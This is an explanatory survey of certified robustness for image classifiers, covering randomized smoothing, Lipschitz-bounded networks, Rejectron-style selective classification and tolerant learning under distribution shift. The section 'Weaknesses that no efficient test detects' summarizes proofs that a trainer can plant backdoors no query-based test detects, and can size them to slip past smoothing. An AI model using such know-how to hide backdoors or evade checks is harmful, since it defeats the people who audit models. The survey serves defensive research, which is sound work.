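Certifying a much larger radius requires more noise (a larger σ), because using more noisy copies increases the radius very little. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius is only about 3.8σ, and ten million copies with the same label would raise it to about 4.8σ. More noise also makes the images harder to classify, so a larger σ allows a larger certified region but reduces accuracy.

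### What a certificate proves

An operator can compute a certificate for an input unlike anything in the training or test set, because the procedure doesn't require the correct label. Suppose an attacker changes a photograph by less than 0.5, and the operator computes a certified radius of 1.0 around the altered version. The original photograph lies within that radius, so g gives both versions the same label.

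A certified label can still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and that adversarial examples can have certificates too. A classifier that labels everything "stop sign" would get a certificate for every picture. Researchers account for this by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that get the correct label and a large enough radius. An operator can't make that check on incoming images because they don't know the correct labels.

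Goodfellow and Papernot described two limits of such local proofs in 2017, and both remain. First, nobody can list all the natural inputs around which a classifier's label should stay constant. Certified accuracy is still an average over a test set, and changing the contrast was enough to expose blind spots in a certified digit classifier. Second, the neighborhoods are somewhat arbitrary. A small norm ball around a stop sign contains only stop signs, but the full region of stop signs is larger and irregularly shaped, and it includes rotated and shifted signs that the ball mostly leaves out.

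A certificate can be much weaker when converted to another norm. For an image with d pixel values, an ℓ2 radius of r covers a change of the same size to every value only if that size is smaller than $r/\sqrt{d}$. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a radius of 1.0 covers less than one level (1/255) per value. Changing every value by one level moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5, and covering the usual limit of 8 levels would take a radius of about 12.2. An attack outside the radius may still fail, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

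Researchers can also design certificates for other attacks. *CertMask* (2025) certifies ImageNet classifiers against any square patch covering up to 3% of the image. A patch describes an attacker with a sticker better than a norm ball does, but certifying against it requires a separate method and proof.

### The size and accuracy of certified models

The main alternative to smoothing limits how sensitive the network itself can be. A network's Lipschitz constant K is the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input. If a two-class network outputs the number f(x) and assigns the label by its sign, that label can't change within a distance |f(x)|/K of x. Finding a small K is difficult. K is at most the product of the layers' constants, but 30 layers with a constant of 1.5 each would give a product of about 190,000.

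Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, keep the product at 1 by using only operations that never increase distances, such as rotations, shifts and absolute values. This let them train certified models with up to 2 billion parameters, when most earlier ones of this type had at most 32 million. The table compares ImageNet results:

| Model | Method | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
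|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Smoothing | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| | Smoothing | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| | Smoothing | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | Lipschitz limit | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| | Lipschitz limit | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a radius of 1.0, the 2019 smoothed classifier still has much higher certified accuracy than the new Lipschitz model. But its guarantee is weaker because each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which Hu and colleagues consider too high for security-critical uses. The Lipschitz model's certificates hold with certainty and don't need thousands of noisy copies of the input. Scaling alone won't close the accuracy gap soon, since doubling the Lipschitz model from 1 to 2 billion parameters raised certified accuracy at this radius only from 21.1% to 22.4%.

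Smoothing has also improved. It needs a classifier that works on noisy images, and a diffusion model can help by removing the noise before the classifier sees them. The certificate still holds because the proof makes no assumptions about f. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the cleaned images still differ from real ones, and that training the classifier on the worst of them improves certified accuracy. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 32.7% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5, and 61.9% on chest X-rays at 0.5.

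On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues' best model has a clean accuracy of 92.7% and a certified accuracy of 81.7% at a radius of 0.14. Changing every pixel value by one level moves even such a small image by 0.22, which is outside that radius. At a radius of 0.42, which covers changing every value by one level but not by two, certified accuracy is 55.8%. The leading adversarially trained model keeps about 75% accuracy when attackers may change every value by up to 8 levels. Proofs therefore cover much smaller changes than the best models withstand in tests, and nobody knows how much of the difference is real robustness and how much is due to attacks that haven't been found.

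Different training methods also trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) obtained higher certified accuracy than CC-DIST, a rival method that generally kept more clean accuracy. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) instead assume that a pretrained network turns the images of each class into a roughly bell-shaped cloud of features. Under that assumption, a simple classifier on those features has a certificate given by an explicit formula. The guarantee of certified accuracy weakens as the features depart from that shape.

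### Why training data can't settle every answer

A certificate doesn't help with an input far from all familiar ones. For example, a rule might label numbers positive inside some unknown interval and negative outside it. If the training set has positive examples from 4 to 6 and negative ones at 3 and 7, only the gaps from 3 to 4 and from 6 to 7 are undecided. A classifier that refuses inputs in those gaps can label every other number correctly, even one million, because the positives form a single interval.

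Now suppose all 1,000 training examples are negative. The positive interval could be in any gap between neighboring examples, or beyond the last one, and the training data don't show which. If the classifier answers "negative" everywhere, an attacker who knows the interval can repeatedly submit inputs from it, and all of them will be misclassified. If the classifier refuses every input between training examples, it refuses nearly everything, including ordinary inputs.

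The problem becomes solvable if the classifier can see the test inputs, even without labels. Suppose there are 1,000 test inputs and 300 fall into the same gap. With ordinary inputs, each gap would get about one and almost never more than 20. The classifier can therefore refuse inputs in any gap with more than 20 test inputs and answer "negative" everywhere else. The positive interval contains no training example, so it lies within one gap, and the classifier makes at most 20 errors wherever the interval is.

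### A selective classifier for arbitrary test inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, extended this idea to many other kinds of rules. They assume that the true rule belongs to a known class C of possible rules. The developer has n labeled training examples, drawn independently from one distribution. The test set starts as n more inputs from that distribution, but an attacker may replace any number of them with anything at all. The attacker knows the true rule, the training data and the algorithm, which is called Rejectron:

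1. Choose a classifier h from C that makes no errors on the training set.
2. Search C for a classifier c that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test set, refuse every input on which they disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and let h label all the inputs that remain.

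The limit on errors follows from the stopping rule. The true rule is in C and agrees with h on the training set. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test set, the search in step 2 could have picked the true rule, and the algorithm would have continued.

The limit on refusals depends on the training set. More than a share ε of the test set is refused in each round, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and no training example is refused in any of them. The unaltered test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, so if the rules in C aren't too complex, a refusal region that contains no training examples is unlikely to contain many unaltered inputs.

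Complexity here means the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the rules in C can label in every possible way. It is 2 for intervals. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of errors on the test set and the share of refusals among the original, unaltered inputs are both at most

$$\varepsilon^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

For intervals, with a million training examples, a million test inputs and δ = 1%, the limits on errors and refusals are both about 0.9%. A developer can lower one limit by changing ε, but this raises the other. For example, lowering the limit on errors to 0.1% raises the limit on refusals to about 8.4%.

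The limit rises quickly for more complex rules. A linear classifier with 999 inputs has d = 1,000, and a million examples give a limit of about 20%. Reaching 1% would take some 600 million labeled examples and as many test inputs. A better algorithm can't avoid this entirely. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes the number of labeled examples has to grow with d/ε². In ordinary learning, where training and test inputs come from the same distribution, the number needed grows roughly with d/ε.

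There is no fixed limit on refusals among the inputs that arrive, because the attacker may have replaced them all. The refusal rate can exceed ε* only by the share of inputs that the attacker altered. If the attacker replaces 30% of the test set and ε* is 1%, the classifier refuses at most 31% of it. Whatever the attacker does, refusals of ordinary users' unaltered inputs make up at most 1% of the test set.

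### The assumptions behind the bound

This guarantee covers much more unusual inputs than a certificate does, but it assumes that the true rule is in C and stays the same after training, which a developer often can't check. Even small departures from these assumptions matter a great deal. For example, if the best rule in C is wrong on 2% of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that the error rate and the refusal rate both stay below 5%.

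The algorithm also has to find the best classifier in C at each step. Training a neural network does this only approximately, and the proof doesn't cover an approximate search that misses the true rule. The test inputs have to arrive in a batch, or the operator has to be willing to correct earlier answers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running an offensive-image detector once a day and having people inspect any images it refuses to classify.

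They tested a simplified version on handwritten letters, training a classifier on 56,000 examples of eight lowercase letters. Half of the test set was new examples of those letters. For the other half, they took one misclassified example of each letter and made 3,000 copies of it, each with a single pixel changed by at most 4 levels. This is close to the test set attack, in which someone repeats an input that the classifier is known to get wrong. A second model learned to tell training inputs from test inputs, and the classifier refused whatever looked clearly like a test input. With a suitable threshold, the classifier made few errors and refused few ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, a network that decides what to refuse without seeing the test set, refused 24% of the inputs and had an error rate of 76.8%.

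A pile of 24,000 nearly identical pictures is easy to notice, so this shows only that the idea can work. An attacker who submits a few varied inputs is harder to catch, and the bound doesn't guarantee detection. A limit of 0.9% on a million inputs allows up to about 9,000 errors. That could be acceptable for a spam filter, but one error may be enough for someone trying to get a single forged document accepted.

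### Tolerating small shifts

Another approach, testable learning with distribution shift, rejects the whole test set if it detects a change from the training distribution. The algorithms are faster, but the early ones could reject everything over a tiny change. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, fixed this for several simple function classes. Their algorithms accept test sets that differ from the training distribution by up to an amount proportional to the target error ε, and still keep errors low.

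They also found faster algorithms that, like Rejectron, refuse individual inputs. Each algorithm looks for a polynomial whose squared values are much larger on the test set than they should be for ordinary inputs. Where the values are extreme, nearly all the test inputs are outliers, so the algorithm can refuse every input in that region without losing many ordinary ones. It repeats this until no such polynomial is left.

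Before this work, the running time of every known algorithm for linear classifiers grew exponentially with some power of the number of input dimensions, even for bell-shaped training data. If a linear rule fits the data perfectly, the new algorithm's running time is about the number of dimensions raised to a power proportional to log(1/ε), where ε is the target error. If no linear rule fits perfectly, the exponent grows roughly with 1/ε⁴, which is on the order of 10,000 for a target error of 10%. The proofs also require the training inputs to follow a simple, known distribution, such as a bell curve in every dimension. Photographs and emails don't follow such a distribution, so these results show what is possible in principle but don't yet provide a tool for such data.

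### Weaknesses that no efficient test detects

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a weakness that lets them change its output on any input by altering the input slightly, and that no efficient test using only queries can distinguish this model from a clean one. For some training methods, even full access to the parameters and training data doesn't help. Passing any number of tests therefore can't by itself show that a model from an untrusted developer is free of such weaknesses.

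The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training produces such weaknesses. It also doesn't invalidate smoothing certificates, which hold for any f, including one with a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing as a partial remedy but warn that it works only if the defender knows how large the alterations can be. Someone who knows the noise level in advance can plant a backdoor that needs a larger change than smoothing protects against.

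### What the guarantees cost

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one graphics card to certify a single ImageNet picture by smoothing, and they certified a sample of only 500. A service that certified a million pictures a day would need almost 1,300 such cards. Labeling a picture without computing its radius takes only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the classifier declined to answer 12% of the time. With 10,000 copies, it declined 1% of the time. An attacker can also cause refusals by changing a picture until two labels get almost equally many votes. Having a person review the refused pictures may work for an upload filter, but it is too slow for a car reading a stop sign.

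Lost accuracy can matter more than computing time. Hu and colleagues' certified model has a clean accuracy of 57.0%, so it mislabels 43% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. An attacker who submits natural pictures would need 2.3 tries on average to find a mistake, compared with about seven against the large DINOv2 model, which has no certificate and a clean accuracy of 86.1%.

Some researchers argue that even an incomplete certificate makes a model more secure. Cullen and colleagues reply that the word "guarantee" may lead users to drop other defenses, and call the result "security theater". Both arguments depend on whether the proof covers what attackers are likely to do. Researchers often certify ℓ2 balls because the mathematics works well there, but few operators would choose that threat model. An operator should therefore describe the likely attacks first and then look for a proof that covers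 them. A copyright detector gains little from an ℓ2 certificate if pirates crop and refilm broadcasts. A patch certificate could be worth some lost accuracy for a camera that people may try to fool with stickers.
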